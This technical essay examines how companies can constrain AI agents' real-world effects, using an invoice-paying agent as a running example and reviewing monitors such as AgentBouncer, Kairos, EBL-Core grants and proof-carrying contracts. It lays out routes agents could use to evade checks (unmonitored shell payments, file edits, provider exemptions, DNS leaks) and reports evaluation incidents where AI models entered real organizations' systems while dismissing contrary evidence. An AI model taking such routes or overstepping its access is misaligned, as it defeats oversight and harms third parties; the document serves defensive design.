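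ARM blocked the final action in all three hand-built attack scenarios, while a simpler version that did not track these connections allowed it. The check took less than a millisecond. None of the scenarios tested whether an agent could bypass the proxy.

Chinaei nevertheless claims that ARM achieves complete mediation because it is the only MCP proxy between the agent and the tool server, leaving no alternative path under that deployment model. He later explains that this depends on routing every tool call through ARM, which he calls "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee."

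The claim also rests on a broader assumption, stated in the threat model, that the agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. This is harder to verify than the routing, which an administrator can check by reading the configuration and testing the connections. Confirming that the agent has no other way to act requires examining everything its processes can reach.

Suppose the invoice company installs ARM correctly and places the shell behind it. ARM treats running code as a sensitive action, so the company could forbid shell commands, but the agent needs them to convert invoices. ARM therefore checks the call that starts a command and allows it. If the command then contacts the bank to make a payment, that payment does not go through ARM. Every tool call has passed through ARM, as the deployment model requires, but nothing has checked the supplier and amount against the rule.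 In the graph test, deleting ARM would still leave a path to the bank.

The clerk who pays from the agent's summary is an even simpler exception, because the agent may not need a tool call to write ordinary text. ARM's guarantee, like Faramesh's, holds only if the company has already closed such routes. *Agenra*'s results similarly assume that all relevant messages, file changes and delegated tasks pass through points its monitor covers.

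### Removing general-purpose tools

A defender of tool-level checks can reply that the agent should not have a shell. If every tool does one specific thing, the check always receives a meaningful tool name and arguments. This is a good answer for the invoice agent, because the company could replace the shell with a tool that accepts a scanned invoice and returns the text.

The company has to make the shell unavailable, because telling the model not to use it leaves the route open. Yu tested this kind of restriction on an agent started by another agent. With a permission check and a filtered list of tools in place, the second agent could not see any of five tools that offered a way around its limits, and an unauthorized action prepared for the test failed. When Yu removed both protections, the tools reappeared and the action succeeded. Yu tested only one such action and did not measure whether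 the restricted agent could still do useful work.

Narrow tools can do more than their names suggest. Yu acknowledges that Metis relies on accurate declarations of what each tool needs and cannot rule out hidden side effects. If the new conversion tool can save its output under any file name the agent chooses, the agent could use it to write to the nightly payment file, so the company would also have to restrict the tool to a fixed output folder. Removing the shell would also leave both the clerk and the agent's access to the supplier register unchanged.

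How much less useful the agent becomes depends on how predictable its work is. If a supplier sends an invoice in a format the conversion tool's developers didn't expect, the invoice agent has to leave it to a clerk, whereas an agent with a shell might have found a way to read it. If this happens only a few times a month, closing a route to the bank account seems worth the extra work for the clerk.

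A coding agent would lose much more. In instruction files from 64 popular software projects, Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 statements that told agents what to do or avoid. About 45% concerned commands, file access or network connections, or the order of such actions. An agent that cannot run commands cannot follow many of these instructions. Even a tool that only runs the project's tests will run the agent's own code if the agent wrote those tests. Developers who want an agent to write and test software therefore have to let it run code, and they need a check that also applies while the code is running, such as *AgentBouncer*'s check on system calls.

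## Checks at the boundary of the agent's environment

Code that an agent writes and runs needs system calls to open files, start other programs or send data over a network. A control that intercepts those calls can check a new script in the same way as a tool the company has used for years.

The company can also put the check further out, at the isolation boundary, which is the edge of the environment the agent runs in. This environment is often a container, which gives its processes their own files and network settings but shares the host machine's kernel, or a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. If everything leaving the environment has to pass through a few known channels, such as a shared folder and a network connection, a control on the host can check those channels without knowing which program inside is using them.

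### The same payment at the boundary

Suppose the invoice agent runs in a virtual machine with its payment tool, its shell and any scripts it writes. The company wants a control at the machine's boundary to enforce its 5,000-euro limit for new suppliers.

| What the agent does | What reaches the boundary | What the control also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| It pays through the payment tool, a shell command, a script or a program it started earlier | A web request to the bank | Where the bank's format puts the supplier and the amount |
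| It pays by clicking through the bank's website | Several web requests to the bank | Which request commits the payment |
| It adds a line to the nightly payment file | A change to a shared file | That a job elsewhere sends this file to the bank |
| It writes a summary for the clerk | Text for a person to read | That the clerk pays whatever the summary lists |

All four ways of paying in the first row produce the same kind of event at the boundary. But the control no longer receives a call named "payment" with labeled fields for the supplier and the amount.

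Encryption would normally hide the contents of the web request too. AgentBouncer and Kairos, two systems that check agents at this level, route web traffic through a proxy that decrypts each request, checks it and re-encrypts it before sending it on. The programs inside have to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the bank's, which the company can usually arrange because it sets up the environment. For connections that don't use web protocols, AgentBouncer's check receives only the destination and the port number.

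*Kairos* describes the lost information as a semantic gap. A rule about tools can refer to an operation and the role of each argument, while a rule at the boundary can refer only to a file or destination and the values sent there. A company can therefore express only some tool-call rules at the boundary.

The invoice company can avoid much of this problem by moving the payment tool out of the virtual machine. Nothing inside then has a good reason to contact the bank, so the boundary rule can refuse every such connection. The 5,000-euro limit stays at the payment tool, where the call still has its labels.

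### Stopping one operation inside a tool call

A coding agent performs thousands of file operations that nobody can list in advance, so flat refusals are not enough to control it. *AgentBouncer*, from November 2026, checks each operation individually. The Linux kernel pauses every system call that involves files, networks, or starting and stopping programs until AgentBouncer allows or denies it. A denied call fails with a permission error, and the rest of the tool continues.

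An average task involves about 28,000 of these decisions. A fixed list of 60 permissions, such as permission to run standard system programs, settles 97% of them, and stored decisions settle almost all the rest. A language model decides the remaining eight or so. It receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the operation itself, and assesses whether the operation is necessary and safe. It should refuse any unsafe operation, even a necessary one. The less obvious the need for an operation, the more confident the model must be that it is safe.

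AgentBouncer's developers tested it with 85 harmful goals, such as deleting system files or sending private data to an outside server. They delivered each goal in four ways: through an instruction added to the task, a tool that did more than its description stated, a script already on the machine, and code in the project that ran along with its tests. This made 340 attacks, each combined with a real software repair task. Without supervision, 99.41% of the attacks took effect. With AgentBouncer, 10.59% (36 attacks) did.

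When there was no attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks under AgentBouncer and 71.47% without supervision. The difference is little more than one task in 85, so AgentBouncer probably didn't affect how well the agent worked. But it increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds.

One of the attacks shows why a record of tool calls isn't enough. The developers gave the agent a tool for checking whether a proposed code change was well formed. The tool ran the check and returned the right answer, but it also deleted a system file containing group passwords. A tool that only ran the check would have produced the same call and output. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the check finish.

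AgentBouncer's developers ran the same attacks against other defenses. Drift, which compares each tool call with a plan drawn up from the user's task, stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that used an added instruction, but none of the 255 attacks delivered in the other three ways. Drift's designers intended it for agents with a small set of fixed tools, and the developers had to adapt it to a shell. A safety classifier that judged every tool call let through only 11.47% of the attacks, but it also refused about 72% of harmless calls, and the agent solved only 1.18% of its tasks.

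Another defense, AgentSentinel, monitors operating system events but reacts only after they happen, by killing the program responsible. It correctly identified the deletion of the password file, but only after the file was gone. In 24 attacks, AgentSentinel killed the program but the full damage still occurred, and in 37 more it acted after part of the damage was done. Overall, 33.82% of the attacks succeeded.

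Besides reacting late, AgentSentinel did not monitor for a program stopping an unrelated program, and 16 of the 20 attacks of that kind succeeded. A check in the operating system therefore needs an inventory too, one that lists the kinds of system call that can cause a protected effect.

Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer were single steps that looked harmless on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Others exploited the fact that, for a change to a file, the language model receives the file's name but not the new text. Of the 20 attacks that put harmful commands in a startup file, 5 succeeded. The invoice company would have the same difficulty with its nightly payment file, because proper and fraudulent entries are both changes to the same file.

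The developers also tried AgentBouncer without the language model, so that it refused everything the 60 permissions did not cover. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks because it could no longer save changes to the project.

### Holding an effect until there is more evidence

A control that must decide immediately will sometimes lack the evidence it needs. *Kairos*, from October 2026, gives the example of an agent that follows a setup guide from an outside source. One step in the guide is to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the project. Many legitimate guides include such a step, so refusing it would often block useful work. But the script may be the first part of a theft, which becomes apparent only when it runs.

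Kairos can therefore release an effect, refuse it or hold it. In the example, it applies the change to a copy of the files that only the agent can use. The agent then saves a version and triggers the script, which tries to send a private key to an outside server. Kairos refuses to send the key and, based on this evidence, also discards the script, so it never reaches the real project.

The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and the monitor runs on the host. For each effect, the monitor first applies a written policy:

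1. If an explicit rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from sources the company trusts, and the destination may receive the data, the monitor releases it.
3. Otherwise it defers the decision to what *Kairos* calls an oracle, which may be a person or a language model.

The oracle receives the user's task and the record of what the agent has done. It can release only effects that the policy deferred, so it cannot overturn a refusal.

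How the monitor holds an effect depends on what the agent needs next. File changes go into a temporary layer, which the monitor later applies or discards. A request that would change something at an outside service waits at the proxy while the agent receives a placeholder response and continues. If the agent needs the real response, such as the contents of a web page, the oracle has to decide before the request goes out.

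Suppose the monitor holds a payment that the invoice agent has submitted, and the agent then tries to email the supplier that the money is on its way. Unlike the approval pauses that *Stop Means Stop* tested, the monitor also holds the email until the payment is approved or refused, because the email would change something outside the boundary. If the oracle refuses the payment, the monitor notifies the agent but can't remove the placeholder from the model's context, so the agent may go on acting as if it had paid.

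The mechanism itself adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request, excluding the oracle's time. The drop in completed tasks can be a bigger drawback than this delay. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, an agent under attack completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos, compared with a published 55.5% for an undefended agent. Tasks that continued after one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, but those that continued after two or more kept only 62%.

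### What Kairos guarantees and what its tests measured

*Kairos* separates confinement, which means that effects can leave only through the monitor, from authorization, which means choosing the right ones to release. It offers three guarantees, all about confinement:

- Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

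If their assumptions are true, these guarantees hold even for an agent that is trying to cause harm. But a monitor that released everything would also satisfy all three. The guarantees ensure that the company has an opportunity to stop each effect, but the company still has to test how well the monitor chooses which effects to stop.

The developers tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text that the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed undefended. A strict version, which refused everything the policy could not approve, stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. On this benchmark, the written policy provided nearly all the security, and holding effects for the oracle let the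 agent complete the harmless tasks that the strict version blocked.

An attacker who can adapt to the defense succeeds more often. On a related benchmark, an attacking model rewrote each instruction over six rounds, learning only whether each attempt had worked, and succeeded in 8.8% of cases. The remaining successes came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. This is a concern for the invoice company because its agent's whole job is to act on documents from strangers.

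None of these tests used the virtual machine's boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside a single program, so the developers converted each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The policy also specified whether each tool's action was reversible and which argument contained its destination. The monitor therefore had much of the information that a real boundary check would lack, and may make worse decisions without it. AgentBouncer's 10.59% is better evidence on this point because its developers ran real commands against decoy files and servers. The two percentages are not comparable because the attacks and tasks differed.

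### Channels that the guarantees assume away

The first guarantee depends on the monitored channels being the only ones. *Kairos* has three channels, for the project's files, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives the task and reads the answer. The paper also assumes that the host and the monitor work correctly, and it excludes attacks that break out of the virtual machine. A company could invalidate the guarantee without any attack by attaching a second shared folder for convenience, or another network connection for maintenance.

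A monitored channel can also carry effects that the monitor doesn't hold back. Kairos passes the agent's answers to the user without delay, and its developers don't address harm that the text alone might cause. If a clerk pays whatever appears in the invoice agent's summary, the summary can lead to a payment without violating any of the three guarantees.

The connection to the model provider needs the most attention, because an agent that uses a commercial model has to send text to the provider's servers at every step. Kairos treats this connection as internal. It decrypts and logs the traffic but always releases it, on the assumption that the provider does not collude with an attacker.

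Even with an honest provider, the exemption can leave routes unchecked. Some providers' services can search the web or run code on the provider's machines, so a request to the model could produce an effect somewhere the monitor doesn't cover. And if the exemption depends only on the provider's address, a program inside the boundary could send the company's data to another customer's account with the same provider. In the graph of routes, both cases give the agent an unchecked arrow to the provider, and the analyst has to examine what the provider can do from there.

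The company can narrow the exemption. The proxy already decrypts the traffic, so it could require the company's own account and block every feature except text generation. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove the connection, as *Kairos* points out, but that isn't possible with a model available only from its provider.

*AgentBouncer* instead runs the software that drives the model outside the container that holds the tools, so the tools don't need to contact the provider. But the driving software is then outside the boundary, so the company has to trust it. *AgentBouncer* assumes that this software comes from a trusted vendor and that no attacker has changed it.

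### Refusing every connection by default

Network rules can remove many routes without judging individual requests. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out such rules for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. The design assumes an attacker already controls the agent, so it can't depend on anything the model has learned or been told.

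The rules block all connections into and out of the agent's part of the system by default, then allow the agent to reach the service that looks up internet addresses, the tool gateway, and one model provider. Sandboxes that run the agent's code normally have no outside connection. The agent also has no network path to the Kubernetes API server, which accepts commands to change the system. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials for the API server and make changes on the agent's behalf.

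This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults applied to a network. A list of permitted destinations blocks every address not on it, including any that everyone forgot, whereas a list of forbidden destinations would require the invoice company to remember every address at which its bank accepts payments. The shell could still read the copy of the bank credential in the settings file but could not send it to the bank. The rules would not stop the agent from adding a line to the nightly payment file, because editing a file doesn't open a network connection. To prevent that, the company would have to keep the folder containing the payment file out of the agent's environment or make it read-only.

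Exceptions to the default need as much care as the default. Outside services often change their IP addresses, so Podala Narasimha identifies them by name. This requires network software that can apply rules to names, and as of late 2026 the standard network component in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service could not do this. A company using that service would have to add other software or send all traffic through a proxy.

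The example rules also let the agent look up any name on the internet. A lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner, so a program could leak small amounts of data in the names it looks up. Limiting lookups to the permitted destinations would reduce this risk. Podala Narasimha does acknowledge that data can leave through the model provider. The architecture is a design supported by worked examples, with no measurements yet of how well it stops attacks or how much it slows an agent down.

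### Test environments that were not isolated

A company may also believe that an environment has no outside connection when it does. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into the computers of fictional companies. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had noticed it. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

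In a follow-up in September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident from January, about six months before anyone discovered the open connection. The first review had relied on an automated search that missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In a similar incident at Google, the company's Gemini model guessed login credentials during a test in May and entered three websites that it took to be part of the exercise. Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, confirmed this, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular had run that test too, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in some of its environments. Irregular regards the cases at Google,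 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as a single issue, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often isolation fails across the industry, but they show that one supplier's mistake can affect several customers who all rely on its description of the environment.

In Anthropic's own incidents, the models had an "open path" out because somebody had connected their environment to the internet by mistake. Anthropic contrasts this with an earlier case in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Stronger isolation software might have prevented the escape at OpenAI, but it would have made little difference in Anthropic's incidents.

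Developers disagree somewhat about how much to blame the models. Google does not consider its case an example of misalignment and points out that Gemini stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. Anthropic at first emphasized that its models had believed they were in a simulation, but later concluded that they had tended to dismiss evidence to the contrary and had pursued the task recklessly. It also believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all of the incidents. Stopping after entering someone else's system is better than continuing, but nothing checked the entry before it took effect.

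Adding a monitor such as Kairos might not have helped. If the same mistake had left a second connection open beside the monitored one, the monitor's log would have looked normal because traffic on the second connection would never have reached the monitor. Anthropic says that measures such as carefully validating every internet access path before the exercises began could have prevented the incidents. A simple check is to have a program inside the environment try to contact a harmless outside address that the company controls. If the program gets through, the environment is not isolated. If it fails, the company has ruled out only that kind of connection to that address and still has to test the others.

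## Making the target refuse actions without a valid decision

An open connection does much less harm if the system at the other end refuses the request. When the invoice company's shell presents a genuine credential, the bank pays because it checks nothing else. The company could instead arrange for the bank to pay only when a request carries a grant from the control for that exact payment. Nothing the agent held would then be enough on its own to move money, whichever program or machine the agent used.

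This idea is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that a system accepts as proof that whoever presents it may use a particular object. A grant is a ticket of this kind, valid for one payment of one amount to one payee within the next few minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend locks that need two keys, a principle they call separation of privilege, because different people or programs can then keep the keys. A bank that requires both a credential and a grant applies this principle, so a copied credential is not enough to make a payment.

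### Closing five routes at the bank

The company's inventory listed five ways to make a payment without going through the control. If the bank requires a grant for every payment, it can refuse payments made in any of these ways.

| Route | What reaches the bank | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| The shell uses the copied credential | A valid credential and no grant | Refuses |
| The agent adds a line to the nightly payment file | A batch in which one line has no grant | Refuses that line |
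| The shell uses the console an administrator left signed in | A valid session and no grant | Refuses |
| The recovery tool resends an approved payment | A grant that has already paid once | Refuses |
| The clerk pays from the agent's summary | The clerk's login and no grant | Refuses until the clerk gets a grant from the control |

As the clerk's row shows, staff have to submit their own payments to the control. This takes longer than using the bank's website, but the control then compares each payment with the purchase orders.

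The bank's check covers only payments. The supplier register still needs its own check, because a false entry could lead to a valid grant for a fraudulent payment. The mail server that sends out suppliers' bank details also needs its own check.

One leftover credential can reopen several of these routes. Suppose the bank keeps its old programming interface running for a year so that customers can switch gradually, and that interface accepts the old credential without a grant. The shell can then use its copy to pay any amount the bank allows. If the nightly job still uses the old interface, adding a line to its file also triggers a payment. The company should cancel the old credential at the bank, because that disables every copy. Deleting the copy in the settings file would leave any others working.

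The key the control uses to sign grants needs even more protection, because anyone who has it can authorize any payment. The company also has to find out who can switch off the grant requirement at the bank. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly explain that to know whether someone can read a file, one must also ask whether that person can change the list of permitted readers, then whether they can change who controls the list, and so on.

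### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes paying a supplier 4,200 euros. A grant for this payment could work as follows:

1. **Fix the action.** The company's software writes every detail that affects the payment in a standard form, including the payee's account number, the amount and the currency. It then computes a digest, a short code that in practice changes whenever any of those details changes.
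2. **Decide.** The control compares the payment with the purchase orders, the supplier register and the limits.
3. **Issue.** If the control approves the payment, it creates and signs a grant containing the digest, a unique number and an expiry time ten minutes away.
4. **Check at the target.** The payment tool sends the payment and the grant to the bank. The bank computes the digest again from the payment it has received.
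5. **Use once.** If everything matches, the bank marks the grant as used and makes the payment in a single step, so that neither can happen without the other.
6. **Expire or revoke.** The grant expires if nobody uses it within ten minutes, and the company can revoke it sooner. A used, expired or revoked grant never becomes valid again.

Let *x* be the payment that the control approved, *x*′ the payment in the request, *h* the digest function, *t* the current time and *t*ₑ the expiry time. The bank pays only if the signature is genuine, the grant is still unused and unrevoked, and

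*h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) and *t* ≤ *t*ₑ.

Suppose that, after the approval, the agent reads an email claiming that the supplier has changed banks. The model puts the new account number in the payment request and attaches the existing grant. The supplier's name, the amount and the invoice are unchanged, but the digest is different, so the bank refuses. If the supplier really has changed banks, the company needs a new decision about paying the new account.

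The bank can catch this change only because the first step included the account number. If the standard form had contained just the supplier's name, both payments would have had the same digest and the bank would have paid the new account. The same problem arises if the control approves "pay supplier 118" and the payment tool looks up the account number afterwards, because anyone who edits the register in between can redirect the money. EBL-Core, the specification for grants by Wu and colleagues, prevents this by requiring every detail that affects the action to have a definite value before the decision. If someone chooses the payee later, the payment counts as a different action and needs its own decision.

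A grant offers no protection if the account number was already wrong when the control approved the payment, as with the forged invoice.

### What EBL-Core specifies and what its tests covered

EBL-Core, published in September 2026 by employees of a security company, separates several things that people tend to call "approval." The decision is the control's result for one exact action. A record called an execution release contract preserves that result and everything it depended on, but does not authorize anyone to act. That authority comes from a grant issued from the record. Redemption is when the target checks the grant and carries out the action.

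This separation lets a company keep its approvals for years as evidence without filling the archive with credentials that could be used to move money.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the process with a request to transfer up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, to an approved recipient called Alice. The exact action is a transfer of 7,500 USDC. A root policy sets a maximum of 10,000, and an operational policy lowers it to 9,000. The operational policy can add to the root policy's restrictions but cannot remove them, so a local administrator can't use it to raise the maximum.

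The control also needs evidence that the recipient is on the approved list, that the account has enough money and that enough people have approved the transfer. It classifies the evidence for each requirement as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence counts. If the service that reports the balance doesn't answer, the control must refuse. Once the control has issued a grant for the transfer to Alice, a request to send the money to Bob fails because it doesn't match the grant.

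Wu and colleagues tested these rules with a small Python program for this one kind of transfer:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 34 static test vectors (fixed inputs with a known correct answer), including malformed requests and missing evidence | All 34 gave the expected decision and reason |
| 15 lifecycle and mutation checks, including altered records, expired grants and second uses | All 15 gave the expected result |
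| 100 trials in which 32 requests tried to use one grant simultaneously | Exactly one request succeeded in each trial, producing one effect |
| 100 races between using a grant and revoking it | No effect occurred after a revocation |

Across the simultaneous trials, the program therefore refused 3,100 of 3,200 requests, which is the right result. But the test was easy, because the program kept its grants in memory and used a lock to admit one request at a time, and the protected effect was a test event inside the same program. A bank with servers in several cities would find it much harder to ensure that only one request succeeds.

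A separate verifier recomputed the decisions. While writing it, Wu and colleagues found that their two programs classified a transfer with an empty target differently, and they corrected this before the final run. However, both programs use the same code for the standard form and the digest, so an error there could go unnoticed. The tests are good evidence that the rules are precise enough to implement, at least for this kind of transfer.

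As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, EBL-Core leaves complete mediation to the deployment, so an agent could still bypass the check through an administrative interface that the check doesn't cover, a credential the agent holds independently, or a component that ignores grants. They also don't claim that the evidence is true, that the original request reflected what the person wanted, or that the target carries out the action correctly.

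In their view, anyone who claims that a deployment is secure must state which effects it protects, which components can produce those effects, where the grants are checked and which other routes are closed. Whoever makes the claim must also identify the trusted components and keys, and the failures the claim doesn't cover. For the invoice company, the statement would have to include the bank's old interface.

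### Decisions that go out of date

Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted remembered approvals and warned that the system must update every one of them if the authority changes. A grant is a remembered approval, because the bank may rely at 10:08 on a decision that the control made at 10:00. Restricting the grant to one exact payment and a short period reduces the danger, but the authority could still change during those eight minutes.

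Suppose the company limits total payments to a new supplier to 5,000 euros. The agent requests two payments of 3,600 euros, and the control approves both before either has gone through. Each decision was correct when the control made it, because the supplier had not received anything yet. If the bank checks only the signatures, digests and expiry times, it will make both payments and the supplier will receive 7,200 euros.

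EBL-Core deals with this by requiring another check at redemption. The policies, the evidence and the recorded circumstances must be the same as at the time of the decision. The first payment raises the supplier's total from zero to 3,600 euros, so the second grant no longer works. A new decision would refuse the second payment because the total would exceed the limit.

The bank's software must also make the second check and the payment in one indivisible step. If it checks the total, pauses, and then pays, another payment could go through during the pause. Wu and colleagues explicitly rule out rechecking the conditions and then acting in a separate step.

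Requiring every recorded circumstance to stay the same can be stricter than necessary. In the example transfer to Alice, these include the exact balance and the ledger's version number. Any unrelated payment from the account would change both and invalidate every outstanding grant, even if plenty of money remained. A new policy version also invalidates earlier grants, even those for payments it would allow. On a busy account, the control might have to make the same decisions repeatedly.

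Revocation is harder to handle when an action takes a long time. Saltzer and Schroeder considered an owner who withdraws access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but stopping them immediately may seriously disrupt their work. Under EBL-Core, the outcome depends on whether redemption or revocation comes first. This works well for a bank transfer. But if an agent redeems a grant to start an hour-long export of customer records, revoking the grant ten minutes later would be too late to stop it. The company could divide the export into small batches and require a grant for each.

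The bank's servers need one authoritative record of which grants are still valid. The bank can verify a grant's signature without contacting the company, but the signature stays the same after someone has used or revoked the grant. Giving each grant a unique number doesn't solve this if two servers keep separate lists of used numbers, because the agent could use the same grant once at each server.

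The control may also store its own earlier decisions, as AgentBouncer does to avoid querying its language model for every operation. If the invoice company's control has stored a supplier's approval, it has to discard it when someone removes the supplier from the register. Otherwise it could issue a new grant based on the old decision.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, published in October 2026, Ciliberto and colleagues place the agent inside a system called the Airlock (unrelated to the containment study of the same name). The Airlock holds whatever the contract protects, such as money or documents, and the agent can act only by asking it to run a tool. With each request, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will comply with the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

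Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The agent therefore finds the proof, and nobody has to trust its reasoning because the proof can be checked. The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one.

Ciliberto and colleagues use the example of a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros including fees, allows only the designated consulate to receive the passport, and permits only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300 euros for the agency's fee. It pays the fee once the agency's agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

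In an example session, the agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests one from a rating model that both parties agreed on, and the hotel gets a 5. When the agent asks again, it receives the same recorded answer. Reusing the recorded rating protects the family, because otherwise the agent could keep asking until it got a 7. A hotel may improve or get worse, so the contract can specify when new evidence justifies another assessment.

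Later, the agent reads an email that tells it to send the passport to an unknown address. When it tries, the Airlock refuses because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock doesn't have to recognize the email as an attack. The agent also can't copy the passport into another message, because it never receives the passport's contents.

For each tool, the contract includes a model, a description of everything that could happen during a call. Let *s* be the situation before the call and *i* the agent's input, such as a hotel and a price. *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that the model allows the situation *s*′ to occur during the call, and *C*(*s*′) means that *s*′ satisfies the contract. The agent must prove that

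for every *s*′, if *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), then *C*(*s*′).

If the model allowed no outcomes, this statement would be true automatically, so the agent must also prove that at least one outcome is possible. Where the agent can't see everything, the proof must hold for every situation consistent with what it can see.

In the session, the agent books a hotel for 900 euros. Suppose it then tries to book another for 1,200 euros. The model allows the hotel to charge the full price, which would bring the total to 2,100 euros and break the contract, so no valid proof exists. A second hotel costing 1,100 euros or less would fit the budget.

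The Airlock also handles the delay between the decision and the action differently from EBL-Core. It keeps updating its view of the situation while the agent prepares a proof, and the proof must cover every change that could occur during a specified number of updates. A small change in the account balance need not invalidate the request if the agent has proved that the action would still be safe. Each accepted proof works for only one call, and a proof becomes useless if the agent has made another call since the view on which the proof was based. The agent therefore can't prepare two bookings against the same remaining budget and make both.

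If its assumptions are met, the guarantee is that the contract's conditions hold at every moment from the contract's start to its close, even if the agent is malicious. Ciliberto and colleagues have also written the argument in a form that the Lean proof checker can verify. But two of the assumptions are particularly difficult to satisfy.

First, the agent must be isolated. If it can reach the family's mailbox directly and finds a scan of the passport there, it can send the scan without going through the Airlock. Isolation must also prevent changes to a request after the check. If another program can replace the consulate's address after the Airlock accepts the proof, the passport can go to the wrong place even though the check was correct.

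Second, the models must describe the tools accurately. Suppose the model for hotel bookings treats the agreed price as the maximum charge, but a hotel adds a fee of 80 euros. The agent could correctly prove that a booking of 1,100 euros fits the remaining budget, and the family would still spend 2,080 euros in total. Better proof checking would not prevent this. Someone has to establish that the hotel or the payment provider enforces the maximum.

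Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured whether agents can find the necessary proofs quickly enough or whether people can write contracts that express what they want. For example, someone writing a contract could require a flight and a hotel but forget to require matching dates. The approach seems most promising for routine actions with clear numerical limits, where the proofs are often simple arithmetic and companies can reuse the same models many times.

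### Services that cannot check a grant

Many existing services can't check a grant. An old accounting database may accept anyone with the right password, and a bank may be unwilling to change its systems for one customer. Wu and colleagues require an additional verifier when a service's own credentials can't represent the exact action or show whether someone has already used the grant.

The invoice company could build a small payment service that checks grants and holds the only credential the bank accepts for payments. The bank would still see an ordinary customer with an ordinary credential, so the company would have to close the other routes itself. It would need to cancel the old credential, route the nightly file and the recovery tool through the new service, and remove payment rights from the administrator's and clerk's accounts. If any other credential still worked for payments, the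 agent might be able to use it to avoid the check.

This arrangement is weaker than a check at the bank because any credential the company overlooks still works. But it is usually better than leaving the credential where the agent can read it, and it puts the check in one place the company controls. The new service should build each bank request from the approved payee and amount. If it forwards the agent's text instead, that text may contain instructions the grant didn't cover.

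The company also can no longer mark the grant as used and make the payment in one step, because the two records are now on different systems. If the service pays first and crashes before recording the use, it may pay again when it restarts. If it records the use first and crashes before paying, the supplier may not receive the money.

Ciliberto and colleagues choose the second order for payments. Their routine records each instruction before sending it and keeps the record even if no confirmation arrives, because the provider may already have acted on the instruction. The invoice company should do the same, since a late payment annoys the supplier but a duplicate may be difficult to recover. After a timeout, an employee can look up the payment at the bank and request a new grant only if the first payment didn't go through.

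Some banks and payment providers offer features that help. If the bank ignores repeated requests with the same unique reference number, the service can safely resend a payment after a crash. If the bank can require a second approver for every payment, the company could make its new service one of the two approvers. The clerk could not then complete a payment alone, even through the bank's website.

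If none of this is possible, the company can't claim that the control is the only route to a payment. It can still limit the loss by moving most of its money out of the agent's reach. If every credential the agent might obtain works only for a separate account with 20,000 euros and no overdraft, unchecked payments can't total more than that until someone refills the account.

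## Other agents as routes to the same effect

Even an agent that has lost every credential can ask another program to act for it. The company might also run a treasury agent, which has payment rights at the bank because it moves money between accounts and settles urgent bills. If the invoice agent can message the treasury agent, and the treasury agent tends to carry out such requests, the invoice agent has a route to a payment. Deleting the control from the graph leaves that route intact unless the control also checks the treasury agent's actions.

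### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the treasury agent's position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone else gets it to use that authority for their own purposes. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

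The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, but it could not indicate which authority it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, the same kind of ticket as a grant, which both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would then have had to supply a ticket for the billing file, which the customer did not have.

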